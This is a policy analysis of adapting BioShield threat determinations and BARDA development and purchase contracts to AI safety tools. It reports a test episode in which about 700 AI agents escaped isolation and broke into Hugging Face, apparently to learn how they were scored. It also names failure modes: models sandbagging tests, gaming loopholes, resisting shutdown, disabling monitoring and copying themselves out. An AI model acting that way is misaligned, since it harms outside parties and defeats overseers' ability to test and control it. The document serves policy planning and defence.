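The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, could supply some of the missing evidence. Frontier developers already let it evaluate models before release, as OpenAI noted in a policy proposal annotated in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). These arrangements are voluntary. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers recommended making CAISI the lead federal office on AI risks, but they expected voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient as companies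 had more to lose from openness.

Officials would have more difficulty getting evidence about AI threats than about biological ones. The Secretary of Homeland Security can draw on classified intelligence about pathogens and the people who might use them, but much of the evidence about an AI model belongs to the company that made it. If Congress gave an official the power to make threat determinations about AI but no right to see test results, the official would depend on developers to report the danger of their own products.

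The other measures of 2026 do not fill the gap. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. In October, Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". As intelligence chief, Clayton is well placed to gather evidence for a finding, but creating a purchase fund requires an act of Congress.

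Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, but it was still a discussion draft in June and had no legal force. AI developers' own proposals mainly concern the release of models. OpenAI suggested mandatory CAISI evaluations that could not block a release. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. That power would be much stronger than a material threat determination, but it serves a different purpose.

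### Three test cases

Suppose Congress passed a law that kept the BioShield test but replaced the list of agents with threats from AI. Recent events offer two cases for trying out the test, and a long-standing worry about future systems is a harder third case.

#### A model that reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities.

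OpenAI's test results would be a natural starting point for a determination, but they would not be enough. OpenAI tested its own product, so a government would want to repeat the tests before spending public money on the basis of the results. The tests also measure what the model can do, but not how much harm would follow.

Homeland Security's method for anthrax could be adapted to fill that gap. Analysts would ask how an attacker could obtain such a model, whether by buying access, stealing the weights or waiting for a free model to match it. They would estimate how many copies the attacker could run and how many power companies, water suppliers and hospitals use software with similar flaws. They would also estimate how quickly those flaws could be repaired, which would play the role that weather plays in the anthrax estimates. If the vulnerable software served 10 million people and repairs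 in the first week protected half of them, 5 million would still be exposed at the end of that week. A figure like this could support a claim about the whole population.

The NSA director could provide the tests. The Secretary of Homeland Security would be the better person to make the finding, because the secretary's department includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works with the operators of essential services.

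Deciding what the determination should name is harder. "GPT-6 Astra" would be too narrow and soon out of date, since other models will reach the same level. Naming "AI with advanced cyber capabilities" would be too broad, like naming knowledge of microbiology instead of anthrax, because the same abilities help defenders find and fix flaws.

The nerve agent entry on the existing list of material threats covers every chemical weapon that works by blocking a particular enzyme, including ones nobody has made yet. An AI determination could likewise define a threat by how it causes harm. For example, it might name the use of AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in software that runs electricity, water or hospital services. That description would cover future models and exclude most ordinary uses of AI. The government could respond by buying tools that repair such flaws.

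#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

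This evidence is stronger in one respect, because the event happened and investigators could study the records. It shows that a leading developer failed to contain its agents. But the direct victim was a company, and a break-in at one company is much less serious than a threat to the American population. Officials would have to argue that the same failure could harm a hospital network or a power grid.

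They would be entitled to try, since anthrax determinations also rest on hypothetical attacks. But those scenarios start from a bacterium whose behaviour scientists can measure. A single break-in gives little basis for estimating how often AI agents will escape from a test, what they will attack or how far they will get.

It is also unclear who should make the finding. Homeland Security works with the intelligence agencies to understand adversaries, but this case had no adversary. The June order has the same limitation. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which fits a criminal with an AI tool much better than a developer whose test went wrong. CAISI has more relevant expertise but no power to make a determination.

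Officials would have to name something like "AI agents that escape from developers' tests" in the determination. Even if they accepted this as a material threat, they would struggle to justify a purchase. The accident began inside a rich company, and the remedy is better isolation and monitoring, which the company can buy for itself and a regulator can require. Under BioShield, officials decide separately whether the country needs a countermeasure and whether that countermeasure lacks a commercial market. This would let them recognise the danger without spending public money on the remedy.

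#### A future misaligned system

The third case is a future AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and can prevent them from stopping it. No such system has existed.

A threat may qualify for a determination even if no instance of it exists. BioShield covers "emerging" threats as well as current ones, and smallpox has a determination although nobody has caught it for decades. But scientists have studied the smallpox virus and know how it spreads and how deadly it is. A determination about a misaligned AI system would rest on theoretical arguments and on experiments with weaker models.

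Officials would also lack a recognised way to measure the danger. Khan points out that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, or for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies it measures. Until such methods exist, supporters and opponents of a determination could disagree about the same model and have no test to settle the matter.

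Egan and colleagues reject policies based only on speculative fears, but they also warn against waiting for a threat to materialise, because defences take time to develop. They propose improving the government's knowledge and preparing plans that it can put into effect quickly.

Biodefence planners face a similar problem with diseases that do not yet exist. ASPR has a general entry for emerging infectious diseases, and also lists drug-resistant microbes and eight virus families that might produce a dangerous new virus. These groups guide research and planning, but the general entry has no material threat determination, so BioShield would not normally guarantee a purchase.

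The same arrangement would suit misaligned AI for now, because naming "misaligned superintelligence" as a threat today would give suppliers no idea what to build. An official could list kinds of failure that deserve research, such as models that hide their abilities during tests or agents that resist shutdown. The official could also publish in advance what evidence would justify a full determination, such as repeated observations by independent evaluators of a model disabling its monitoring and copying itself to outside computers.

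### Gains and costs

A determination gives Congress and the public a specific reason for the spending. "AI safety" can mean anything from correcting a chatbot's mistakes to preventing human extinction, and a purchase programme defined that broadly would attract vendors of all kinds. Naming a specific threat would exclude most of them and let companies know which problems might earn a contract before they committed their own money.

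The value of this gain depends on how strictly officials apply the test. A list that keeps growing, without probabilities or a duty to act, can become a formality. BioShield reduces that risk somewhat by requiring separate decisions on whether a countermeasure is needed and on the merits of each product. An AI programme would need those later decisions even more, because some AI safety tools already have private buyers.

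Delay would do more harm than it does in biodefence, where a bacterium changes little while officials deliberate. Open models follow the most advanced ones so closely that a determination that took a year might arrive after anyone could download a model with the capability it described. New legal terms can take much longer than a year to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and according to Khan, four years later there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report.

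AI determinations would also meet political resistance that biodefence determinations have not. No company sells anthrax to the public, so none loses customers when the government calls it a threat. An AI determination could suggest that the main product of some of the country's richest companies endangers the population.

The June order's scheme was voluntary, but the pressure over it gives an idea of how they might respond. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for a nearly identical order in May, then abruptly cancelled the event after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the President's former AI adviser David Sacks. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days' access to covered models, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*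 calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version. Makers of safety tools could also lobby in the other direction, for determinations that would create a market for their products.

Secrecy makes political pressure harder to detect. The NSA's test of cyber capabilities is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials applied the threshold fairly. Secrecy would also make work harder for suppliers, who need to know what their products have to defend against. Officials could keep the details of attacks secret and still publish the type of flaw, the services at risk and the standard a repair tool must meet.

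A list of threats draws attention away from whatever it omits. The material threat determinations omitted coronaviruses, and a similar list for AI could have such gaps too, especially since surprises may come more often in AI than new pandemics do. The best protection is to require a determination for large purchase guarantees but not for research and early development grants, just as BARDA can work on influenza without one. A mistaken omission would then delay a purchase but would not stop research on the problem.

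### An AI determination with an expiry date

The BioShield statute sets no expiry date for a determination. That does little harm with plague, which will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. An AI determination should lapse unless an official renews it. For the cyber threat in the first case, it might read:

> The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of the National Security Agency, determines that the use of AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in software that runs electricity, water or hospital services is a material threat to the United States population, sufficient to affect national security. The determination is based on government tests of AI models from at least two developers and on an estimate of how many people would lose these services in a plausible attack. The Secretary will publish a summary of both. The determination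 permits, but does not require, the purchase of tools that find, repair or contain such flaws. It does not permit the purchase of any safeguard that the law already requires an AI developer to provide. It expires 18 months after signature unless the Secretary renews it based on new tests. Expiry prevents new contracts but does not affect contracts already signed.

Testing models from two developers would show that the threat was wider than one company's product, and would make it harder for a single developer to prevent a finding by refusing access. But officials might have to wait for a second company to catch up, so Congress could allow a shorter-term determination, perhaps for six months, based on one model.

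The 18-month period is a compromise. Officials would have to start renewing a determination almost as soon as they had signed it if it lasted only six months, while a five-year period would let the list fill with threats that newer models or better defences had greatly changed.

The final sentence protects suppliers. A company might need three years to build a reliable repair tool, and it would not start if the government could escape its promise after 18 months by letting the determination lapse. A company without a contract would still risk the determination expiring before it could win one. The Secretary could reduce that risk by announcing the renewal decision six months before the expiry date.

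## Funding for late-stage development

BARDA can pay a company to develop a drug without promising to buy it. BARDA's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), its standing invitation to companies to submit proposals, covers research and development but excludes purchases and the construction of facilities. A company may therefore complete every stage of such a contract and have no buyer for its approved drug.

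The section of the U.S. Code that governs BARDA, *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority*, lets the agency fund the design of animal tests, methods of making a product in bulk at consistent quality, and work to extend its shelf life, in addition to clinical trials.

A company that wants a contract usually calls BARDA's technical staff first. It then sends a short summary of its product and data, and writes a full proposal only if BARDA invites one. BARDA gives itself up to 120 days to answer each document, so the company may wait eight months for decisions alone.

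BARDA also requires products to meet minimum technology readiness levels, which measure how far a technology has moved from an idea towards everyday use. A company can claim a level only after finishing all the work that level requires. BARDA refers less mature projects to NIH's infectious-disease institute and other funders of early research.

### Paying by stages

BARDA expects most companies to propose a contract that reimburses or shares their costs. The company's share should reflect how much the work would improve its expertise or competitive position. A firm that could reuse a new manufacturing method for a profitable cancer drug should pay a larger share than one whose method is useful only for a Marburg pill.

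The government reimburses developers only up to a limit. For example, a contract between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the vaccine maker Moderna covers the company's costs plus a fixed fee, with a ceiling of $483,298,520. Moderna spends anything above that at its own risk.

If the work will take more than a year, the company must divide it into segments, each with results that support a decision to continue or stop. The later segments are usually options that only the government can exercise.

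Suppose the Marburg pill needs $10 million for safety trials, $20 million for animal studies and $70 million for large-scale manufacturing. It has a 40% chance of passing the safety trials and, if it does, a 50% chance of passing the animal studies. A government that commits all the money at the start spends $100 million. With stage gates it always spends the first $10 million, but it spends the $20 million in only 40% of cases and the $70 million in only 20%. Its expected cost is $10 million + $8 million + $14 million, or $32 million.

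The gates protect the company less well, because it can do good work and still lose the next option if priorities change or Congress cuts the budget. Sandeep Patel directed DRIVe, BARDA's venture-style division, from 2020 to 2024. In the Statecraft interview *How to Invest Federal Funds Like a VC*, he said companies most often asked him, "If we're successful, what's next?" He thought milestone contracts partly address this concern, and that private investors are more willing to join when they can see a next stage.

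BARDA also provides expertise and facilities that a small company may lack. Its contractors can use flexible factories and a network of laboratories for animal studies, and they can consult advisers on trials, manufacturing, quality control and FDA rules. Patel said that clinical trial experts constantly advised DRIVe's partners on the design of their studies. Congress lets BARDA hire such specialists outside the usual civil-service procedures and pay scales.

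### One antibiotic, from contract to bankruptcy

In August 2010 BARDA gave Achaogen, a small San Francisco company, a contract to develop an experimental antibiotic later named plazomicin. BARDA wanted a treatment for plague and tularaemia that would also work against infections resistant to older drugs. The contract was worth $27 million over two years and could grow to $64 million, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS funds development of drug for plague, tularemia* (2010).

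It eventually grew to almost twice that. Achaogen's *AKAO 2017 Annual Report* gives the steps:

| Date | Decision | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Base contract for two years | $27.6 million | $27.6 million |
| September 2012 | Option 1 | $15.8 million | $43.4 million |
| April 2013 | Option 2, for a phase 3 trial (the last large trial before approval) | $60.4 million | $103.8 million |
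| May 2016 | Option 3, for the phase 3 trial known as EPIC | $20.0 million | $123.8 million |
| April 2017 | Increase to option 1 | $0.5 million | $124.3 million |

BARDA committed only 22% of the final sum at the start. It exercised the first option in the year that Achaogen completed its mid-stage trial, and saved most of its money for the final trials. When Achaogen (2016) announced the third option, it also announced a sale of about $25 million in shares and warrants to new investors. The timing fits Patel's view that public money attracts private money, but one such coincidence doesn't prove it.

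The FDA approved plazomicin in June 2018, but only for complicated urinary tract infections in patients with few or no alternatives. Achaogen had also sought approval for a group of highly resistant infections, but the FDA refused because the trial had enrolled too few patients.

In *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*, Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth (2024) used the company's accounts to reconstruct what followed. In 2014 a financial analyst had forecast American revenues of $63 million after approval, but plazomicin's sales in 2018 were $0.8 million. Hospitals had cheaper drugs, and the narrow approval kept the number of patients small. Meanwhile, Achaogen had to build a sales force and pay for further studies that the FDA required. One of its executives later put the fixed costs after approval at $35 million for a single approved use of the drug.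 The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

Achaogen got 71% of its lifetime funding from private investors, 26% from public sources and 3% from philanthropy. BARDA's contract therefore helped attract a large private investment in the drug, and those investors lost the most when it failed to sell.

BARDA's stage gates worked reasonably well in this case. Funding depended on the evidence, and the drug reached approval. But a development contract ends when development does, and Achaogen's worst year came afterwards. In a statement issued after the approval and republished by Santelog, the company said it hoped a BioShield request for information would lead to a request for proposals, and so perhaps to a purchase. CIDRAP News' *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* reported that campaigners for new antibiotics took the bankruptcy as proof that push funding needs to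 be paired with pull funding.

Antibiotics are an unusually hard case because doctors hold new ones back to slow the spread of resistance. But any agency that pays only for development risks the same outcome.

### Agreements outside the procurement rules

Most federal contracts follow extensive procurement rules. Congress also lets BARDA sign "other transactions", which the law defines mainly as agreements other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, so most of those rules don't apply.

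HHS's *Other Transaction Agreement (OTA)* (2018), between the health department and the drug company Genentech, shows one way the two sides can use this freedom. It ran for five years and covered a portfolio of possible treatments for influenza, other infections and mustard gas exposure. A committee with two voting members from each side reviewed progress, proposed new candidates and recommended how to move money between them. If the committee could not agree, the question went to one senior manager from each side.

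Under an ordinary development contract, the government can exercise an option on its own. Here the two sides first had to agree on the work, the budget and how to split the cost. Either side could also leave for any reason after consulting the other and giving 90 days' notice, and the government would still reimburse the costs it had agreed to cover. These terms suit a large company that does not need the government's money and would refuse a rigid contract.

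The published agreement has the amounts blacked out, so outsiders cannot judge whether taxpayers got a good deal. Patel observed that the flexibility of these agreements may also make contracting staff more cautious, because they can no longer rely on standard clauses. DRIVe therefore set up a separate team to specialise in the agreements.

BARDA has also used consortia, which are groups of companies that sign up in advance and can start work quickly. After the COVID-19 pandemic, it planned them on the Defense Department's model, according to Pink Sheet's *For Next Pandemic, BARDA Proposes New Consortia For Rapid Response*. BARDA's *Full TechWatch Presentation Guide* now directs companies to two of these consortia as alternatives to the standing invitation.

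### DRIVe and the antiviral prize

DRIVe, the Division of Research, Innovation and Ventures, takes risks that the rest of BARDA avoids. Patel argued that BARDA needs its reputation for reliably delivering products, so it is reluctant to risk failure. A separate division with its own name can fail more often and pass its successes on. During his four years there, DRIVe's regular budget grew from $25–30 million to about $100 million a year, and its staff from 10–15 people to about 60.

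Much of BARDA's work does not depend on knowing what the next threat will be. One programme funded tests and treatments for sepsis, a dangerous immune reaction that can follow many kinds of infection. Another worked on a test that could identify a new pathogen without being designed specifically for it.

DRIVe also set up a venture capital partnership. BARDA contributed $250 million, and a private manager had to raise money from other investors. Patel described the model as half public and half private. The manager invests in companies whose technology is useful to BARDA and can also earn money elsewhere. For example, an Ebola vaccine has almost no commercial market, but a technology for making vaccines can have one, as mRNA does. The government's profits go into new investments rather than back to the Treasury.

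According to Patel, BARDA's venture fund is the only one that a federal agency has created through an other transaction. BARDA received the authority in 2017 but did not invite bids from managers until November 2020. Patel helped design the fund and gave no figures for its returns, so his interview is better evidence of how the fund works than of its results.

BARDA has since added the SMART Antiviral Prize, which rewards work on drugs that could treat several viruses from the same family, such as dengue, Zika and West Nile. In August 2026, ASPR announced nine winners of the opening stage, who receive $2.5 million each, and raised the competition's total from $100 million to $150 million. The next stage will pay up to $52.5 million as teams reach milestones.

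The prize combines push and pull funding. A team has to win a competition to receive the $2.5 million, but the money then supports its next round of studies, much as a grant would. The prize also funds an earlier stage of development than BARDA usually does, since the teams are still looking for promising compounds. BARDA evidently thinks that different products may need different kinds of payment, and that it sometimes can't wait for others to supply candidates.

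### How BARDA differs from DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious research to find out whether something new is possible. Patel placed it, with NIH, among the earlier funders whose results BARDA later develops. BARDA typically asks the narrower question of whether a particular product can pass its trials, meet FDA requirements and be manufactured in sufficient quantity.

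The two agencies need different staff and tolerate different failures. A DARPA project may be worth the money even if it only disproves a bold idea, whereas a BARDA project that produces an excellent scientific paper but no medicine has failed at its main task. Patel also thought that agencies modeled on DARPA neglect problems that look technically dull. His example was self-applied vaccine patches, which use fairly straightforward technology but which nobody had brought to market.

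### Whether AI safety has the same gap

A funding gap like the one BARDA addresses exists when a project has a promising result, but the next stage is expensive and investors will not pay for it. Existing AI safety programmes mostly support work before that stage.

The earliest-stage public programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. It funds research on how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme exploring whether mathematical proofs could guarantee that an AI system stays within safe limits. The programme aims to produce working demonstrations, but much of the underlying science is unsettled.

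DARPA's programmes are closer to products. TRACTOR develops ways to translate software automatically from the programming language C into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. The AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in prizes to teams that built systems to find and repair software flaws. When it ended in August 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, added $1.4 million to help the teams adapt their systems to software used in critical infrastructure.

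Going by the last two figures, the organisers spent about twenty times as much on prizes for building the systems as they added for getting them into use, so there may be a funding gap at the later stage. But this doesn't prove a shortage, because adapting software usually costs far less than a clinical trial, and companies can pay to adopt a good tool themselves.

Philanthropy could greatly increase the funding available. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged an initial $25 billion for health research and for technical work to make society more resilient to AI. It did not say how much would go to each. Even a small part of that sum would exceed the funding from all the public programmes above. The foundation could pay for late-stage work, although a supplier of tools for checking OpenAI's models would have reason to want another funder as well.

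None of these programmes supports a safety tool from prototype to finished product, the way BARDA supports drugs. The case for creating such a programme depends on how much that development costs, which varies far more among AI safety tools than among drugs.

The middle stage is short for agent monitors. A company can sell an early version, watch how it fails and release a better one a month later, which would be illegal with an untested drug. Hardware that protects model weights is more like a medicine. Engineers have to design and manufacture chips, test them against attacks in a laboratory and then make them work together in a large data centre, and a mistake found late can force them to start again. Private investors might share the cost because banks and hospitals could use some of the same components, which would make the hardware a good fit for a fund like DRIVe's.

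Software repair is an intermediate case. Inventing a repair tool may cost less than proving that its repairs don't break a hospital's systems. A government could fund this work in stages, as BARDA does. It might pay $5 million to test a tool on 100 programs, with an option to spend another $20 million adapting it for several thousand more if at least 80% of its repairs removed the flaw without causing a new one. If the tool failed that test, the government would have spent $5 million rather than $25 million.

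An office funding AI safety tools would need staff who understand the software well enough to judge whether a company has reached a milestone. Being free to ignore civil-service pay scales, as BARDA is, would help it recruit, but frontier developers can offer engineers far more than any government. Patel's suggestion of hiring experienced people from industry for four to five years seems more realistic than trying to match industry salaries for a whole career.

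### Three proposals

The closest American proposal is *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists. It recommends a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, led jointly by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The consortium would use other transactions to avoid slow procurement.

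Kraprayoon would match the type of funding to the maturity of the technology, with fast grants for fundamental research. Where engineers can define clear milestones, as with secure environments for training large models, he suggests specialised research organisations and market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets agreed terms. He says they are meant to cross the "valley of death", a phrase BioShield's critics used in 2005.

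Agencies could begin by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance (checking that AI systems are reliable and safe). Kraprayoon admits that this would probably mean starting smaller. He estimates that an accompanying fellowship programme would cost about $40 million a year, including its grants. He does not say in the memo who would manage a particular product through several years of development, which is what BARDA does best.

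Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, focuses on tools for Security Level 5, a standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. Nevo argues that no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model while defending it against such a state.

Nevo's plan has stages somewhat like BARDA's. Federal agencies would fund research on secure hardware until it reached at least technology readiness level 5, where components work together in realistic conditions but there is no finished product. The Defense or Energy Department would then build small pilot data centres that could run AI models but not train them from scratch. If the pilots succeeded, full-scale government-owned facilities would follow, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants DARPA to build on its TRACTOR programme to make the software safer.

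The sum is far larger than a typical drug contract, which makes the gates more valuable, because a failed full-scale facility could waste billions, much more than a failed pilot. The size of the sum also strengthens the objection that developers should pay, since they would be among the main beneficiaries. Nevo points out that, besides the harm to outsiders, a company loses ground to competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. That is at least as good a reason to make every developer contribute as it is to offer a subsidy. If the government owned the facility, it could charge developers to use it.

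The third proposal, *Assuring Growth*, is a British memo that Kraprayoon and Bill Anderson-Samways wrote for UKDayOne and the Social Market Foundation. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), it recommends a "market-shaping" programme that would bring public and private investment into Britain's AI assurance industry. Economic growth is part of the appeal, so the memo's aim differs somewhat from BioShield's.

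Neither Kraprayoon's memo nor Nevo's plan mentions BARDA, and no published proposal for AI safety appears to name it as a template. The resemblance probably arose because people facing similar problems chose similar tools. Nobody has therefore worked out in public how BARDA's contracts would have to change for AI.

### When the work is still research

Much of AI safety is not ready for a development contract. A company can't write a credible production plan for a detector of deceptive AI if scientists don't yet know how to recognise deception reliably. A company paid to try might produce polished software that measures the wrong thing.

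Most of this objection can be met by following BARDA, which turns immature projects away and tells them who else might help. An AI development office could likewise send most interpretability work to programmes such as the Alignment Project and reserve its own money for repair tools and secure hardware. The office would be smaller and narrower in scope as a result, but there would still be a reason to have one.

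Progress from research to product is less orderly in AI, however. A test suite that was ready last year may need new research this year because models have become more capable, whereas a drug that has passed its safety trials does not return to the laboratory for that reason. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models recognise some tests and increasingly exploit loopholes in them.

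A development contract could require the tool to pass an earlier gate again whenever a substantially more capable model appears. If the tool failed, the supplier would get a fixed period and a modest sum to repair it before the government stopped paying. BARDA's timetable would also have to be shorter. Waiting eight months for decisions is tolerable for a drug that needs ten years of work, but the AI model a tool was designed for might be out of date before the contract began.

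### Access to frontier models

BARDA can offer a small company a laboratory, test animals and a factory, but an AI development office could not offer a frontier model, because it belongs to a developer that may see no benefit in sharing it.

The problem is worse for tools that need more access to the developer's models and systems. A company that repairs software can use any model it can buy. A company that writes tests for dangerous capabilities may need a version without the usual safeguards, because testing the ordinary version would show only that the safeguards work. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity needs access to that activity, and a security system for model weights has to fit the developer's data centre, so both are difficult to finish without the developer's engineers.

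Kraprayoon proposes that developers give the consortium access to their models and computing power in exchange for government-funded researchers, early use of the results and a share in the intellectual property. Developers would keep full commercial rights, and the government could use the technology for its own purposes. This exchange is attractive to a developer that wants the tool anyway, but less so to one that would be helping to build a test that might delay its own next release.

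Developers have recently shown some willingness to give outsiders access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier laboratories (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). But an evaluator's access does not automatically extend to a supplier. An evaluator examines a model and reports on it, while a supplier may need several years of access to build a product it will also sell to the developer's competitors.

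A government could also build on the access it already has. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes turning CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers into procedures for emergency access. Development work would need a more regular arrangement, which could be modeled on the Genentech agreement. That agreement makes the developer a full party, sets up a joint committee to settle disputes, and bans passing the developer's restricted data outside the government without written permission. Its 90-day exit clause would have to be removed, because a developer that could withdraw at will could end a project just before an embarrassing result.

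Wider access also creates a security risk, because each supplier with access to a model's weights is another company thieves could attack. Suppliers could do their early work on open models and use a frontier model only for the final stages. They could do those stages inside a secure facility, such as the pilot data centres in Nevo's plan, without taking a copy of the weights.

Tests on open models will not show whether a tool works on the most capable systems, so a developer could still block some tools by refusing access. The government should find out whether developers will grant access before it spends much. It could make a signed access agreement the first milestone in the contract and pay only for preparatory work until the supplier had one. If developers refused to sign for a tool that the public needed, more development money would not help, and Congress would have to decide whether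 to require access by law.

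## Guaranteed purchase contracts

Achaogen had a development contract and an approved antibiotic, but too few customers to keep it in business. Under a BioShield contract, the government picks a company and agrees to buy a stated quantity of its product at a stated price, often years before the product is ready. The Congressional Research Service describes this as defining the product's minimum value, since the company can still sell to other customers.

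### The terms

The basic rule in the U.S. Code is that the company receives nothing until it delivers a portion of the order that the health secretary accepts. There are two exceptions. If the secretary decides that a project needs money early to succeed, the government can advance up to 10% of the contract's value, which the company must repay if it fails to perform. The contract can also provide 5% for each milestone the company reaches, up to half the total, and the company keeps that money even if the product fails later. (The wording leaves some doubt about whether the 10% advance counts towards the limit.)

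Under a $400 million contract, each milestone is worth at most $20 million, so a company would have to reach ten of them to collect the full $200 million available before delivery. It receives the other $200 million only when it delivers the product.

Contracts normally run for five years. A first contract can run for up to ten if the work is complex, and each renewal can add up to five more. The government may pay a lower price for doses that the FDA has not yet approved, then pay more after approval, including for doses already in the stockpile. It may also make the company its only supplier for the length of the contract, or pay a fee for spare factory capacity in case it suddenly needs more doses.

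These purchases are not fully guaranteed. The government can still end a contract for its own convenience, leaving the company with the rights that ordinary procurement law provides, and its promise to buy depends on the money Congress has set aside.

### What milestone payments change

Suppose a company must spend $80 million on a first stage of development, which has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the company spends $160 million on a second stage, which has a 60% chance of success. The company's expected cost is $80 million + 0.5 × $160 million, or $160 million, and its chance of delivering a product is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

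If the government pays only on delivery, the company needs a price of $160 million ÷ 0.3, or about $533 million, to break even on average. That is more than twice the $240 million it spends on a successful attempt, and the difference covers its spending on the 70% of attempts that fail.

If the government instead paid half the price as soon as stage one succeeded, the company would have a 50% chance of receiving the first half and a 30% chance of receiving the second. On average it would collect 40% of the price, so it would break even at a price of $400 million.

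| Outcome | Chance | Company's result if paid only on delivery ($533 million) | Company's result if half is paid after stage one ($400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one fails | 50% | Loses $80 million | Loses $80 million |
| Stage two fails | 20% | Loses $240 million | Loses $40 million |
| The company delivers | 30% | Gains $293 million | Gains $160 million |

The government's expected outlay is $160 million either way. The milestone lowers the headline price by moving some of the risk to taxpayers, who now have a one in five chance of spending $200 million and getting no product.

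This ignores interest and risk aversion, both of which favour milestone payments. If investors want a return of 15% a year and the government borrows at 4%, paying the company $100 million five years early costs the government about $22 million in interest and saves the company about $101 million in returns to investors. A small company that could not raise the money at all gains even more.

However, a company that has just collected $200 million for stage one would do better to stop there, because stage two costs $160 million and offers a 60% chance of another $200 million, which is worth only $120 million. A contract can oblige the company to continue, but officials would find it hard to tell an honest effort from a half-hearted one. The government could instead offer a smaller milestone payment. With these numbers, the most it can pay after stage one without giving the company a reason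 to quit is $160 million out of a total price of about $427 million, or 37.5%.

Congress's limit of 5% per milestone helps keep the company from stopping early. Ten milestones would normally be spread over both stages, so the company would always have more to collect by continuing.

### One company or any company

Under a BioShield contract, the government chooses the company at the outset, and only that company can collect payment. This differs from an advance market commitment, though people sometimes describe BioShield as one. In an advance market commitment, a sponsor publishes a standard, a price and a total sum, and then buys from any company whose product meets the standard.

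The public call for a countermeasure lies somewhere in between. It does not name a company, but whoever answers it still has to negotiate the quantity and price.

If the contract is open to two companies like the one above, with independent chances of success and the payment split equally if both succeed, the chance that at least one delivers rises from 30% to 51%. However, each company now expects to win only 25.5% of the payment, so the payment must be $627 million for either to break even. The government's expected outlay doubles to $320 million, because it is in effect paying for two development programmes.

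An open commitment makes sense when officials can't tell which company will succeed, or when a second attempt is worth paying for. A contract with a named company is better for a small firm with one product, because the firm can show investors a signed promise and collect milestone payments during development.

Both arrangements require the buyer to describe the product in advance, which is much easier for some AI safety tools than for others. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney considers which work philanthropists could usefully fund by paying for results, and he is most optimistic about hardware. The AI Futures Project has argued for fitting data centres with devices that would let them run AI models but not train new ones. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of these devices, since engineers could specify them in detail. He puts systems for controlling untrustworthy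 AI somewhere in the middle. He doubts that anyone could write a detailed specification for a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he thinks a prize for a particular approach to interpretability might be out of date within a year.

He also warns that companies will exploit a badly written target. This danger is greater for governments, because they find it harder than philanthropists to refuse to pay for a useless product that technically meets the contract's terms.

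### VaxGen and the vaccine that was not ready

In November 2004 HHS signed the first BioShield contract, agreeing to buy 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small American biotechnology company, for $879 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The existing vaccine required six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster, and the government's infectious-disease institute wanted one that needed no more than three.

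VaxGen had three years to deliver, according to The Pink Sheet's *Anthrax Vaccine Is HHS' First Contract Award Under Project BioShield*, and the FDA had to clear the vaccine for emergency use. The first 25 million doses were due within two years, a deadline GAO later judged unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. VaxGen signed under the 2004 rules, before Congress introduced milestone payments, so it was much like the company in the example that is paid only on delivery.

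GAO's 2007 investigation found that the award had come years too early. VaxGen was still working under development contracts from the infectious-disease institute and did not yet know how to keep the vaccine stable or make it on a large scale. The purchase contract interfered with that work. Health officials told GAO they had been 80% to 90% confident of success, but they had not based this judgement on any objective measure of the product's maturity. VaxGen's officials accepted the terms even though they knew their chances were limited.

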